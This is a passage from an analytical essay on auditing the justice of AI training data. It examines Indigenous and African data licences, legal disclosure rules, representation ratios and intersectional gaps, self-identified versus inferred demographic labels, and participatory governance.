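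It has written these ideas into a family of licences named after *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License* covers the service through which other software can use its language tools. Its terms work as follows:

- Access depends on purpose. Te Hiku may let people use the tools if their intentions fit Māori customs and values.
- Guardianship of the service stays with Te Hiku.
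- Some uses are off limits. As Kukutai (2024), in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*, reports, users may not use the service for surveillance, for tracking, to build collections of Māori text or speech, or to mine Māori data. They also may not do anything inconsistent with the principles of Māori data sovereignty. Everyone who wants access must sign a legally binding agreement to this effect.
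- People who send data to the service keep guardianship of them, and can choose to let Te Hiku use them to improve it.
- Te Hiku can revise the licence, which it calls a work in progress.

Te Hiku Media's terms for user data differ between its tools. Under the *Kaituhi Kaitiakitanga License*, which covers a transcription tool, users keep guardianship of what they upload. Under the licence for Rongo, a pronunciation app, Te Hiku Media becomes the guardian of the data users share and may use them to improve its models, for purposes that fit the licence's values and the revival of the Māori language. A Māori user of both apps therefore has more control over an uploaded interview than over a practice recording. That may be a fair exchange for a free language lesson, but an auditor who read only one of the licences would misjudge who controls the data in the other app.

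An auditor would also have trouble with the tests of "intentions" and "principles", which leave a lot to Te Hiku's judgement. A record of requests, with the decision and reason for each, would help a lot without loosening the terms. Changes to the licence text are less of a problem, because Te Hiku publishes the history of each licence and the auditor can cite a dated version.

**The Esethu Framework.** Rajab, Aremu and colleagues (2025), in *The Esethu Framework*, describe a licence for African language data and a first dataset that uses it. The dataset contains ten hours of isiXhosa, a South African language with about eight million native speakers, read aloud by four men and four women. The team came mainly from the South African AI company Lelapa AI and the transcription company Way With Words, with colleagues at universities and at Masakhane, a network for African language research.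 Their licence charges some users and lets others in free:

- Anyone may copy, share and adapt the data for research and other non-commercial purposes, under a standard Creative Commons licence. They must give credit and release whatever they build from the data under the same terms.
- Anyone who wants to use the data commercially must ask the data partner and sign a separate agreement.
- Commercial users pay a fee, but the fee is waived for African entities. The team counts a company as African if it has its registration and headquarters in an African country, or if it operates elsewhere and its largest shareholding is African.
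- Under the commercial agreement, all proceeds go to one of its two parties, which may spend them only on producing more isiXhosa data or, if both parties agree, data in other African languages.

This is clearer than Te Hiku's licence, and an auditor could check most of it from a company register and a set of accounts. Its weak point is decision-making. Rajab and colleagues write that ownership should remain with native-speaking communities, but the published part of the agreement concerns the two parties that made the dataset. That part gives speakers no vote on fees or on which language gets the money. The eight speakers did benefit from what the team calls a fair rate of pay, but a one-off payment for reading aloud is different from a say in the business.

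The expected return is also doubtful. Rajab and colleagues project that reinvested fees could grow the dataset from ten hours to 893 in a year. They assume that monthly income starts at 1% of the dataset's production cost and rises by 20% each quarter. On a plain reading, that adds up to about 16% of the production cost over twelve months, which would pay for less than two more hours at the same price. They also call the growth roughly fifty-fold, but 893 hours is about 89 times ten. The reinvestment clause is good, but this projection shouldn't count as evidence of benefit.

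### Can a closed dataset pass?

The case for restricting data starts from the same inequality as the vaccine example. Te Hiku argues that most Indigenous people lack the resources to benefit from open tools and data, so opening everything would mostly help outsiders. It calls this a new, digital colonisation. Rajab and colleagues make nearly the same argument about African companies. If access is judged from the position of the people who are shut out, restricting data can improve it by giving them time and bargaining power.

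Restrictions can also shut out the communities they are meant to serve. Te Hiku warns in its own article that when communities withhold knowledge to keep it safe, they may keep it from their own members and interrupt its passage from one generation to the next. It responded by putting local language content on an online platform, since 84% of the tribes' members live outside the far north. This seems like the right kind of evidence for judging access to a closed dataset. Such a dataset should pass if the people it describes can use it more easily than they could under an open licence, if outsiders can apply and get a reasoned answer, and if benefits demonstrably return to the community. A dataset that fails the first condition should not pass, regardless of who controls it.

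By that test, Te Hiku does well on use by its own people, but its handling of outside requests is harder to judge without a published log. The Esethu licence does well on outside requests because research use needs no permission, but there is not yet evidence that benefits return. How to weigh a pass on this test against a low score for openness also depends on the other criteria.

Control over data can also mean gaining access to more of it. Kukutai describes how Māori tribes long struggled to obtain government data about their own people. During the Covid-19 pandemic, a platform run for the tribes gave them vaccination rates, which they used to plan outreach block by block. Kirikowhai Mikaere, who works on data for a national forum of tribal leaders, said in RNZ's *Iwi leaders unveil AI safeguards to protect Māori data* (2025) that data sovereignty is "really not about restriction".

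Licences have limits, since a company that is refused access to Te Hiku's recordings can look for Māori speech elsewhere. Te Hiku's chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, told Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, that it was "concerning" to see a non-Māori organisation release a speech model using Māori. Kukutai notes that New Zealand has no law on Māori data sovereignty and that its Privacy Act does not recognise collective privacy. She thinks the best defence may be Māori communities themselves. Voluntary adoption of Te Hiku's licence helps a little. One government lab uses it by default for cultural content, according to Digital.govt.nz, the New Zealand government's digital site.

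Deciding who counts as local is a problem for licences too. In 2020 an expert committee in India proposed giving communities rights over non-personal data, so that they could earn economic value from the data and limit harm. It defined a community as any group "bound by common interests and purposes" that interacts socially or economically. A government body or non-profit organisation would act as trustee for a dataset if enough members supported it. de Souza and Bhardwaj (2024), in *India's Conception of Community Data and Addressing Concerns for Access to Justice*, list several problems with the proposal. Farmers may form different communities, with different interests, depending on whether they share a region, a crop or a worry about the climate. An algorithm may group people who do not know they belong together. And the committee gave members no way to deliberate when they disagreed about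 a dataset.

India's 2023 data protection law left out non-personal data, so nobody has tested the committee's scheme as law. De Souza and Bhardwaj suggest that members need a recognised basis for belonging, a chance to take part and a way to leave. An auditor can apply these criteria to a language licence. If one organisation represents all isiXhosa speakers, the auditor should ask how a speaker could object to a sale and whether she could withdraw her recordings.

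### Who pays for the growth of data

Access also depends on who bears the burdens of data, and licences rarely mention these burdens. Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026), in *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*, tried to measure some of them. They collected metadata, such as size, language and number of downloads, for 554,300 of the 570,802 datasets that the public platform Hugging Face hosted on 1 December 2025. They also surveyed data workers in Kenya.

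Anyone can upload to the platform and most datasets are free, but use is very uneven. The top 1% of datasets account for 87.3% of all downloads. The platform does not publish where downloads come from, so this figure does not show who is downloading. Among datasets that report a language, English-only data make up 57% of the volume, although only 18% of the world's people speak English. The datasets include 7,934 languages, but 96% of these appear only in multilingual datasets, typically in very few. Only 57,484 datasets, about a tenth of the sample, had language labels, so the language figures describe the better-documented part of the platform.

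The energy estimates are less certain. Storing the datasets on Hugging Face's servers has used about one gigawatt-hour. The team estimates that storing copies on users' machines has used over two terawatt-hours, with a carbon footprint equal to the yearly emissions of about 217,000 people. The second figure depends on the assumption that one download in ten leads to a copy kept for three months. The team calls this conservative and the total a lower bound, but if the true rate were one in a hundred, the total would be ten times smaller. Still, most of the storage energy seems to be used outside the platform, where nobody reports it.

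The Kenyan part was a ten-question online questionnaire. In December 2025, a data workers' collective shared it in a messaging channel, and 134 people answered. Most of them label data, and many also moderate content. The most common pay band was $200–300 a month, compared with a national average of $540. Two-thirds (89) had seen graphic content at work, 60 of them every day, and workers who saw more of it did not earn more. Seventy-nine said they had worked directly for a large technology company, most often OpenAI.

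People who join a workers' collective may have worse experiences than those who don't, and the team avoids generalising beyond Kenya. The survey is still useful for an audit because it shows that benefit-sharing should cover more people than the speakers. Someone who spends eight hours a day transcribing or filtering recordings also contributes to the dataset, but neither Te Hiku's terms nor the clauses of the Esethu licence mention their pay. An auditor can ask the dataset's makers for hourly rates, the rules on disturbing material and the name of any contractor between them and the workers.

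Wilson and colleagues want developers to report environmental and labour costs alongside the data. They also propose a tax on companies' data holdings, to discourage hoarding and compensate data workers. They acknowledge that companies could move their data to places without the tax.

### What the law makes developers disclose

Until recently, developers of large AI models could keep quiet about their training data. Two laws now require some disclosure.

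The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots, to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The European Commission issued a template for this summary in July 2025. It requires providers to describe their public datasets, licensed data, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data, and to say how they handled copyright and illegal content. For scraped data, they list the top 10% of internet domains by amount of content, though small companies list fewer. They give the size of the data only in broad bands. The middle band for text runs from one billion to ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

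The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027. The Commission could not penalise anyone for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it can evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The answers go to the regulator, so they do not directly help outside auditors.

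The Act goes further for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or policing. Providers must examine their training, validation and test data for bias and gaps, and the data must be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people the system will affect. These duties come closest to what an auditor of data justice would want, but providers document their compliance for the authorities and do not have to publish the data. The duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 for most such systems, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay that could last until December 2027. Mätzler's account of what began in August 2026 covers general-purpose models, transparency rules and prohibited practices but does not mention high-risk systems, which fits a delay. The compliance records auditors would need may therefore not exist yet.

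California's AB 2013, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems to post a high-level summary of their datasets online. It applies to systems offered to Californians and released or substantially changed since 2022, with exceptions for some security, aviation and defence systems. The summary must include the sources or owners of the datasets, the rough number of data points and when the developer collected the data. Developers must also disclose whether they bought or licensed the data and whether it includes copyrighted material, personal information or synthetic data. The law sets no penalty of its own. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it just before it took effect, arguing that it exposes trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to suspend the law while the case continued.

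Both laws help show what broad kinds of data went into a model, but they do much less to help particular people find out whether their own data was used. Suppose a small radio station put the village's recordings on its website and an AI company scraped them. The station's domain would probably be too small for the EU list, and the California summary need not go into such detail. The speakers could read both documents and still not know whether the model was trained on their recordings. Neither law requires developers to reveal what they paid for licensed data or what they paid the people who labelled it.

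### What outside auditors still cannot see

An independent auditor who wants more than a summary usually depends on the goodwill of the organisation being audited. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) tested how much partial access can mislead auditors. They studied audits of decision-making algorithms, not datasets, but those auditors also had to judge the whole from what someone had agreed to share.

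Researchers trained models on two real datasets. One covered 25,835 people released on parole in the US state of Georgia, and the model predicted who would reoffend. The other covered 221,702 people on low incomes in New York, and the model predicted who had public health insurance. The researchers then simulated audits for racial disparities at three levels of access. Some auditors saw only totals for each racial group, such as the number of correct and incorrect predictions. Others saw individual records with the model's predictions. The rest saw individual records without predictions and had to rebuild the model themselves.

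Even in this simple task, small samples could make the wrong group look disadvantaged. In the parole case, the model slightly disadvantaged Black defendants, by about seven percentage points. When auditors received records for only 1,000 people, more than one sample in ten made white defendants look like the disadvantaged group. With 500 people, a quarter did. Auditors who had to rebuild the model needed about 160% more data for comparably reliable answers. Removing a single important column could also mislead auditors who ran the model on the records themselves, while removing unimportant columns made little difference.

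Group totals, the lowest level of access, worked surprisingly well, even after the simulated organisation added random noise to protect privacy, a technique called differential privacy. A smaller value of its parameter, epsilon, means more noise and more privacy. With more than 5,000 people, the answers were still reliable at an epsilon of 0.05, while 1,000 people required an epsilon of about 0.5. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had only group totals when it investigated the Dutch tax authority's fraud detection for childcare benefits, and its analysis served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings.

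Zaccour and colleagues warn that an organisation can release poor data and claim to be transparent while hiding the disparities its model causes. An auditor can ask how large the full dataset is, how the sample was chosen and which columns are missing, and report "cannot tell" if the organisation won't answer.

Noisy totals might also suit communities that keep their recordings closed. Te Hiku could publish approximate numbers of speakers by age and region, so that outsiders could check who is represented without hearing anyone's voice. Adding noise works less well for small groups. In the method Zaccour and colleagues used, the average error in a count is one divided by epsilon, so an epsilon of 0.5 puts each count off by about two people on average. That hardly matters in a dataset of thousands, but the isiXhosa dataset has four men and four women, and after adding noise its makers might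 report six men and three women.

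## Identity: who is represented, and under which labels

A speaker from the fishing village may be able to download the recordings and share in the income from them, but still be mislabeled in the dataset. The identity pillar deals with this kind of misrepresentation. Leslie and colleagues start from the view that sorting data about people is a social activity, and that those who do it bring their own culture and history to it.

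Under a data justice framework, dataset makers should question harmful categories and resist reification and erasure. Two-way splits such as white and non-white suit the dominant group and lump everyone else together, and a gender field with only two options reifies gender and erases non-binary speakers. Makers should also see misrepresentation as a failure of recognition, meaning a failure to treat someone as having equal dignity and moral standing.

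Recognition widens what counts as harm. Suppose the makers of the speech dataset list a trans man as female. The app may transcribe him perfectly, so error rates would not reveal a problem, but the makers have still wronged him by overriding his own account of who he is. A more accurate model would not put that right, but a corrected label and a say over future labels might.

Under identity, *Data Justice in Practice* lists intersectional erasure instead of recognition. Intersectional erasure happens when makers overlook people who belong to two groups at once. The paper's questions for developers still partly cover recognition, since they include whether labels match how people identify themselves and whether people can contest or correct them. Another question is whether data are missing mostly from particular groups, which auditors can easily forget to check. If 3% of city speakers and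 40% of villagers left their age blank, any figure for age mainly describes city speakers.

### Counting people and naming them

Audits often merge the question of how many people from a group appear in the data with the question of who decided that they belong to it. A dataset can do well on one and badly on the other. If strangers guessed speakers' ages from audio clips, the age groups in a speech dataset could match the census exactly although no speaker had given their age. Conversely, a dataset of twelve people from one street could have entirely correct labels if they described themselves in their own words. The fairness score of Mittal and colleagues adds measures of both, so a face dataset can make up for guessed labels with more balanced groups.

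For the first question, an auditor can use a representation ratio:

R = (group's share of the dataset) / (group's share of the reference population)

A ratio of 1 means that the group's share of the dataset matches its share of the reference population, and 0.5 means that its share of the dataset is half its share of that population. The auditor has to choose the reference population beforehand. It might be all adults in the country for a national dictation app, or people who live by the sea for a storm-warning service.

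The same formula works for intersections, by taking the share of people who are in both groups. Suppose a speech dataset has 1,000 speakers, in a country where 20% of adults are 60 or older and 30% live on the coast:

| Group | Speakers in the dataset | Speakers expected from the census | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60 | 800 | 800 | 1.00 |
| 60 or older | 200 | 200 | 1.00 |
| Inland | 700 | 700 | 1.00 |
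| Coast | 300 | 300 | 1.00 |
| Under 60, inland | 502 | 580 | 0.87 |
| Under 60, coast | 298 | 220 | 1.35 |
| 60 or older, inland | 198 | 120 | 1.65 |
| 60 or older, coast | 2 | 80 | 0.03 |

A dataset can match the census exactly on age and on region, yet include only two older people from the coast when it should include eighty. This could easily happen if its makers recruited older speakers at a day centre in the capital and coastal speakers at a fishing college. Documentation usually reports only the totals for each attribute, which statisticians call marginal distributions, and not the breakdown by combinations of attributes, which they call the joint distribution.

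An auditor cannot check every combination, however. Two sexes, five age bands, ten regions and three levels of education make 300 combinations, so 1,000 speakers would average about three in each, and many ratios would be close to zero by chance. Even a single small group can be missed by chance. If a group makes up 1% of the population and the makers recruit 120 speakers at random, there is a 30% chance that they recruit nobody from the group. It makes sense to choose a few intersections in advance, where there is some reason to expect neglect, and to report the number of people next to each ratio.

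### Right totals, wrong combinations

In April 2026 NVIDIA released Nemotron-Personas-Korea, a set of one million invented Korean adults, each with an age, sex, province, education, job and written life story. Researchers use personas like these in place of survey respondents and to test and adapt language models. NVIDIA lists official statistics among its sources, and *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity* (Bae, 2026) checks the personas against those statistics.

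The share of each sex was within a tenth of a percentage point of the official figure, provincial shares were off by 0.06 points on average, and ages also matched closely. Education was less accurate, with the share of people holding bachelor's degrees about seven points too high.

According to NVIDIA's documentation, sex, income, education and field of study each influence a persona's job independently, and the generator does not model how they interact. Bae therefore knew to look for larger problems in combinations of attributes that include jobs.

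Women hold 9.7% of plant and machine jobs in the official figures and 29.3% in the personas. For craft workers the figures are 11.1% and 24.9%, and for managers 18.8% and 39.5%. The personas therefore overstate women's share of these jobs by a factor of 2.1 to 3.0. Bae treats a ratio of persona share to official share between 0.8 and 1.25 as acceptable, and four of the nine occupational groups fall outside that range. The personas understate women's share of clerical jobs, at 41% compared with 53% in reality.

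Other combinations failed more clearly. South Korea conscripts young men, so at any time 26–29% of men aged 19 to 22 are on active duty. Only 1.1% of male personas aged 19 to 25 were, a lower share than among those in their early thirties. In a survey of recent graduates, 83% of those with education degrees worked in professional jobs, which include teaching, compared with 40% of the personas with such degrees. The survey dates from 2018 and covers only people who had just left university, but Bae argues that these limits cannot explain gaps that large. First names by year of birth and marital status by sex both passed, so the method does not fail every combination.

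Whether the million personas pass one of the audit's tests depends on how a few hundred job titles are classified. Besides the ratios, Bae measured how strongly sex and occupation are linked overall, and set a pass mark of 0.7 times the strength of the link in official figures. The personas scored 0.58 when a program sorted their job titles into official classes, and between 0.71 and 0.73 when Bae reviewed the sorting by hand.

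Broad categories also make a dataset look better. Bae ran the ratio check on NVIDIA's personas for six other countries. Five of ten occupations failed in the American set, where the share of women among construction labourers was about 12 times the official figure. None failed in the French set, but it had only six occupational groups. When Bae merged the Korean jobs into six groups, failures fell from four of nine to two of six. An auditor should therefore use the finest categories the data allow and be suspicious when broad categories show no failures.

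Bae treats these gaps as a matter of fidelity and does not judge whether they are fair. The surplus of women machine operators might be an error, or NVIDIA might have wanted to avoid stereotypes, and the numbers alone are not enough to tell which. The intended use matters more than the motive. The surplus does little harm if the personas are used to train a chatbot, but a researcher who uses them to study Korean working life will miss much of the segregation that Korean women face. The people with a stake in the labels are the Korean workers whom the personas depict.

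### Groups without a column

A representation ratio compares a group's share of a dataset with its share of a reference population, so it can be calculated only for groups that both sources record. If a census and a speech dataset both offer only two genders, the ratio for each gender can equal 1 even though neither source records anyone as non-binary.

Sheppard, Ovalle and colleagues (2026), in *Queer inclusion in speech datasets*, looked for such gaps. They audited six English speech datasets that developers are likely to use for comparing performance across groups, and two smaller ones that researchers had built specifically to include queer speakers. For each dataset they recorded:

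- whether speakers provided their own gender label, and whether they could write it in or had to pick from a list
- what share of speakers had a label outside the male/female binary
- what kind of institution made the dataset, and whether its makers disclosed an ethics review
- how they recruited speakers
- who may use the data, and whether for training, testing or both.

The audit covers only gender, because datasets rarely record any other aspect of queer identity. Of the six general datasets, Meta's Casual Conversations v2 had the highest share of speakers with a label that counted as queer, at 1.44%, or about 80 of 5,567. The Edinburgh accent dataset had one such speaker among 122, and the other four had none.

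Those zeros have different causes. Two datasets offered only male and female. A third, Fair-Speech, excluded its recordings from non-binary people because there were too few, in order "to not show skewed results". Common Voice, to which anyone with a microphone can contribute, offered "non-binary" and "transgender" as options, but none of its 94,911 speakers appears under either. That count depends on who chose to disclose as well as who took part, since contributors may have had good reason not to identify themselves in a public file. An older study that Sheppard and colleagues cite did find speakers labelled "other" in an earlier version of Common Voice, between 8 and 86 depending on the language. All the speech models in that study performed markedly worse for them. The samples were tiny, but researchers cannot detect such a gap at all in a dataset with no such speakers.

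Even a proportionate share may be too small. Trans and non-binary people make up 1.44% of Casual Conversations v2, which may be close to their share of the population in some countries. Sheppard and colleagues still judge this too few to measure disparities reliably, because precision depends on the number of people, not their share. All four authors worked at Meta, which made Casual Conversations v2 and Fair-Speech, so their audit has a possible conflict of interest. But they openly criticize both datasets, and others can recount the labels.

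Sheppard and colleagues explain the shortage through four tensions between the habits of AI research and the needs of queer speakers:

- Scaling versus inclusion: Common Voice has 778 times as many speakers as the Edinburgh dataset and fewer who are openly queer, so an open invitation does not reach everyone.
- Efficiency versus engagement: crowdsourcing is quick, while building trust with a community is slow. The two queer-focused datasets have only 14 and 20 speakers.
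- Access versus autonomy: researchers value open data, but speakers may want to control who uses their voices.
- Static categories versus fluid identities: in one of the queer-focused datasets, people described themselves as trans, non-binary and masculine in various combinations, which a list with one permitted answer cannot record.

All six general datasets used labels that speakers provided, which is better than guessing, but only the Edinburgh dataset let people write their own. Common Voice's form lists "transgender" as an alternative to "male" and "female", so a trans man has to choose between "transgender" and "male" although he is both.

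A language label can hide which countries a dataset represents. For *AtlasNLP*, Nwatu, Amare and colleagues (2026) screened about 120,000 papers in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing, and compiled 13,462 records of new datasets. They then examined which country's people each dataset represents. They counted a country as explicitly represented only when a paper connected the dataset's content, participants or collection to it, so language alone was not enough.

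By that standard, 39 of 197 countries have no records, and another 82 have between one and ten. The United States, China, India, the United Kingdom and Germany account for over a third of all links between datasets and countries. Nwatu and colleagues also divided the datasets into 30 kinds of task, such as translation or question answering, and found no dataset for 79% of the possible pairs of country and task.

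Even with plausible inferences allowed, the team could not identify a country for 74% of the records. A label such as "Spanish" can group Bolivians with Spaniards, much as "non-white" groups different peoples together, because datasets of Spanish from Madrid and from La Paz carry the same label. An auditor should therefore not accept a language as evidence of who is represented. When people checked 400 records, they found that the team's automatic system had assigned the wrong country to 187, often because it had relied on the language or the authors' affiliations. After the team tightened its rules, 177 of those errors disappeared from the explicit results.

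The atlas also distinguishes the country represented in a dataset from the country of the institutions that made it. For 39 of the 62 countries with enough records to compare, fewer than half of the datasets about the country had a local institution among their makers. The share with a local institution was 11% for Egypt and 75% for China. An outside institution may employ people from the country or work closely with them, so these figures are weak evidence about who chose the labels, but an auditor can use them to decide where to ask.

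Nwatu and colleagues warn against using the atlas to rank countries or treating a country as a single culture. They also point out that it covers only one archive, so a blank means they found no documented dataset in that archive, though the community may have plenty of recordings elsewhere.

### Labels that someone guessed

The people pictured in many image datasets were never asked about themselves, so an auditor who wants to count groups has to infer who belongs to each one, and some of the inferences will be wrong. *Fairness is in the details* (Lafargue, Claeys and Loubes, 2025) proposes a statistical test that allows for these errors.

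One study used two collections of faces, 10,000 computer-generated ones and 1,500 from CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. Three non-experts sorted the faces by skin type, and the researchers trained a model on some of these labels to predict the rest. They used an existing classifier for age and gender. The skin-type model was right 76% of the time on the generated faces and no more than 65% of the time on the celebrities, so an ordinary test that treated its labels as correct would be unsafe.

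To illustrate the corrected test for a single attribute, suppose people with very dark skin make up 15% of the reference population, the model puts 5% of the dataset in that group, and its labels for the group are right 76% of the time.

1. Take the 24% of labels that are likely to be wrong, choosing them at random.
2. Replace them with labels drawn from the reference population. The dataset's share becomes about 0.76 × 5% + 0.24 × 15% = 7.4%.
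3. Test whether 7.4% still differs from 15% by more than chance would explain.
4. Repeat with new random draws and take the median result.

The team uses three standard tests and takes the majority result, to reduce dependence on any one method. With the correction, the datasets passed 20 of 135 comparisons with the reference population, and without it they passed 6. The correction also changed 88 of the 126 results comparing men and women, making 84 of them more lenient. Some imbalances were large enough to show even with the correction. In the celebrity set, for example, 73% of the women were in their twenties, compared with 36% of the men.

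The test usefully avoids blaming a dataset for a classifier's mistakes, but every replaced label moves the dataset closer to the reference population, so a worse classifier makes the test easier to pass. If the labels were right only half the time, the 5% in the example would become 10%. Lafargue and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison of men and women tends to be lenient, and explain that they would rather encourage people to use the tool than catch every imbalance. They also hope that companies will use it to check training data under the EU's AI Act. A company choosing its own classifier for these checks would have little reason to find a good one. An auditor could guard against this by setting a minimum accuracy and also publishing the uncorrected result.

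A significance test also differs from a ratio in that its result depends heavily on sample size. With a million Korean personas, Bae found that every province differed significantly from the official figures, although the average gap was 0.06 points. With a few dozen faces, a real absence may not be significant. Lafargue and colleagues describe diversity loss, which is one minus the lowest ratio of any group and is easier to interpret than a p-value. In the table of speakers, it is 0 for age and region separately and about 0.98 for their combinations.

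These calculations do not show who chose the labels. The skin types come from the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to describe how skin reacts to the sun. People know whether they burn, but the three annotators had to guess from photographs. They could not reliably tell two of the six types apart, so the team merged them. The team also sorted everyone into men and women by majority vote, and regrets that this left out trans people. The 97% accuracy it reports for its gender classifier on the celebrities measures agreement with the annotators. Whether the annotators' labels should be final is partly a question for the knowledge criterion.

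### Letting people name themselves

Partnership on AI, a US non-profit whose partners include technology companies, universities and campaign groups, gives the fullest guidance on who should choose the labels. Its *Participatory and Inclusive Demographic Data Guidelines* (McCullough and Villeneuve, 2025) define data justice as people's right, individually and together, to choose "if, when, how, and to what ends" a dataset represents them. This moves the emphasis from fair treatment, as in Taylor's definition, to choice. Even a perfectly balanced dataset would not meet this definition if its makers had never asked people whether or how they wanted to be represented.

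Partnership on AI's guidelines have four principles: organisations should prioritise people's right to identify themselves, define fairness with the people affected, obtain informed and continuing consent, and focus their analysis on the groups most at risk. A working group that included people from Apple and DeepMind drafted the guidelines over 14 months of meetings. Most of its members lived in Europe or the United States, so Partnership on AI paid seven experts from Africa, Asia and other parts of what it calls the Majority World to review the text.

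McCullough and Villeneuve place ways of collecting labels on a continuum, from inference, where people have no say in their labels, through multiple-choice questions to write-in answers. They acknowledge that moving towards write-in answers takes more time and money and tends to produce smaller datasets, and that inference can carry fewer privacy risks. They still recommend self-identification, because wrong labels can contribute to discrimination against individuals and reinforce stereotypes about whole groups.

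*Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* (2022) uses the philosopher Ian Hacking's idea of a "looping effect" to describe how categories can harden. People come to interpret their own behaviour through the category someone has put them in, and make later decisions accordingly. If so, a bad category can help produce the evidence that seems to confirm it.

When speakers describe their own identity in a write-in box, someone has to merge their answers into groups before an audit can calculate error rates. Merging "trans masculine", "non-binary man" and "trans guy" into one row involves the kind of choice that the write-in box was meant to avoid. The dataset's makers can reduce the problem by publishing the merging rule and letting speakers see which row they ended up in.

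The other difficulty is that a person's own label isn't always the relevant one. The sociologist Wendy Roth, whose work the same paper uses, distinguishes several dimensions of race, which can differ with the observer or the method. An employer who discriminates by accent reacts to what he hears, and a camera that fails on dark skin does so however the person identifies. To detect that kind of failure, a tester needs skin tone or perceived race. This is a good reason to record perceived labels alongside people's own, provided they are marked as perceived and not published as facts about the person.

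To assess identity, the auditor needs the questionnaire, the list of options, a record of who filled in each column, and the procedure for correcting labels. Calling thirty speakers and reading them their labels would also help. The labels should pass if people chose their own, or if the makers mark any others as perceived or inferred and offer a working way to change them. They should fail if someone guessed them and the documentation presents them as fact. If no record explains where a label came from, the answer is "cannot tell".

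### When being counted is dangerous

Some people have good reason to stay out of sight, so a group's absence from a dataset may not be a flaw, although the discussion so far has counted it as one. Taylor's pillar of visibility allows for this, and Leslie and colleagues quote a description of visibility as a "double-edged sword".

The case for recording demographic data is practical. According to Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues (2021), in *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*, people who work on fairness in companies often lack the demographic data they feel they need to detect bias, and the available tools for detecting it almost always require such data. A hiring system that rejects older applicants can look neutral for years if nobody records age.

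Being represented in a dataset can also harm people. McCullough and Villeneuve list the growth of surveillance in the name of fairness among the risks to communities, and point to police technology that uses data from marginalised groups against them. People may also reuse data for a purpose that the subjects never agreed to. A US prison tool for choosing rehabilitation programmes was later used to help decide which inmates to transfer, with racially unequal results. Voice recordings are especially risky because they are hard to anonymise. Sheppard and colleagues fear that public recordings with labels could help someone build "gaydar", software that claims to detect sexuality or gender identity from speech.

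Both sides can be right about the same dataset, because the people most at risk of discrimination are often also the most at risk from the data meant to reveal it. Restricting access reduces the conflict. One of the two queer-focused speech datasets is available only to people who first meet the lead researcher and explain their plans. Meta allows developers to test models on Casual Conversations v2 but not to train them on it. This limits companies that follow the licence, but someone building a detector could also use labelled recordings to test it. It would be safer for a trusted organisation to keep the labels, compare them with a developer's transcripts and return only the error rates.

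When a group is missing from a dataset, an auditor should judge the dataset by the reason for the absence. The dataset fails if the form had no option for the group, or if the makers deleted its members' recordings to tidy the results. It should not fail for the absence if the makers offered a safe way to take part and people declined, but the documentation must then state that nobody can use the data to show that a system works for the group. Makers should not be able to claim that they left people out for their own protection if they never asked them, because the same claim could be made about any gap.

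A deeper objection is that including more people may be the wrong aim. Leslie and colleagues draw on the data ethics scholar Anna Lauren Hoffmann, who argues that inclusion can do harm when it leaves existing hierarchies in place. Those already in charge still decide what the system is for and on what terms others may join. For example, a company that sells voice identification to the police might find that its product often fails on trans speakers. If it recruited several hundred of them, paid them well, let them write their own labels and achieved a representation ratio of 1, the police would become better at identifying trans people by their voices.

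One argument for inclusion is that companies will release voice assistants and automated phone lines whether or not trans people are in the data, and those who are missing will get the worst service with no figures to prove it. Research by Andrus and colleagues supports at least the point about proof. Leslie and colleagues also keep inclusion as a goal, but they demand that those who include and those who are included meet as equals, which they call "transformational inclusiveness". The two queer-focused datasets come close to that because researchers from the community recruited the speakers, but with 34 speakers between them they are too small to test most products.

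The first answer is convincing for a phone line that people have to use anyway, because every improvement in accuracy helps the caller. It fails for the police product, because greater accuracy makes that product more dangerous. An auditor can therefore count a good ratio in a dataset's favour only after learning what the data are for, and if anyone may download the dataset, even its makers may not know.

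## Participation: who decides, and who may refuse

The participation pillar concerns who decides what data should be used for. In the police example, the company could pay trans speakers well and let them write their own labels without asking them what the recordings should be used for.

### What the pillar demands

The first of Leslie and colleagues' four demands is to democratise data and the work done on them. Affected people, policymakers and developers should decide together which uses of data are acceptable, from the earliest stage of a project. For the speech dataset, villagers would help decide whether to record anyone at all, as well as which phrases to read aloud.

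The second demand is to see data as relations between people. An ordinary consent form treats a recording as the speaker's property to give away. But if a lender uses the villagers' recordings to recognise their accent over the phone, and then charges everyone who has it a higher rate, neighbours who never signed anything pay more too. Early writers on data justice complained that individual rights don't cover such effects, so Leslie and colleagues want communities to govern data collectively as well. By that standard, a signed form from every speaker doesn't show that the village agreed. *Data Justice in Practice* omits this demand, although it still tells developers to seek public consent.

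Leslie and colleagues also want people to reject participation that preserves domination. Joining a project can make a harmful arrangement look normal, so communities need a real option to refuse. The team considers refusal a form of participation. Their last demand is transformational inclusiveness, or participatory parity, which means inclusion on equal terms. An auditor could test this by asking whether the villagers, like the makers, can call a meeting, add to the agenda and see the budget.

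The developers' guide illustrates the participation pillar with Women in Machine Learning and Data Science, a group that runs coding events to bring more women and gender minorities into open-source software. These events help more people build the tools, but they don't give the people a dataset describes any power over it, so the example is of little help to an auditor.

### From supplying data to owning it

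People use "participation" for very different amounts of power. Sherry Arnstein, an American policy adviser, made this point about US programmes for poor neighbourhoods in 1969, using a ladder with eight rungs: manipulation, therapy, informing, consultation, placation, partnership, delegated power and citizen control. She called the lowest two non-participation and the next three tokenism. Residents had power over the outcome only from partnership upwards. Her main complaint, as recounted in *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022), was that participation that doesn't redistribute power is "an empty and frustrating process for the powerless".

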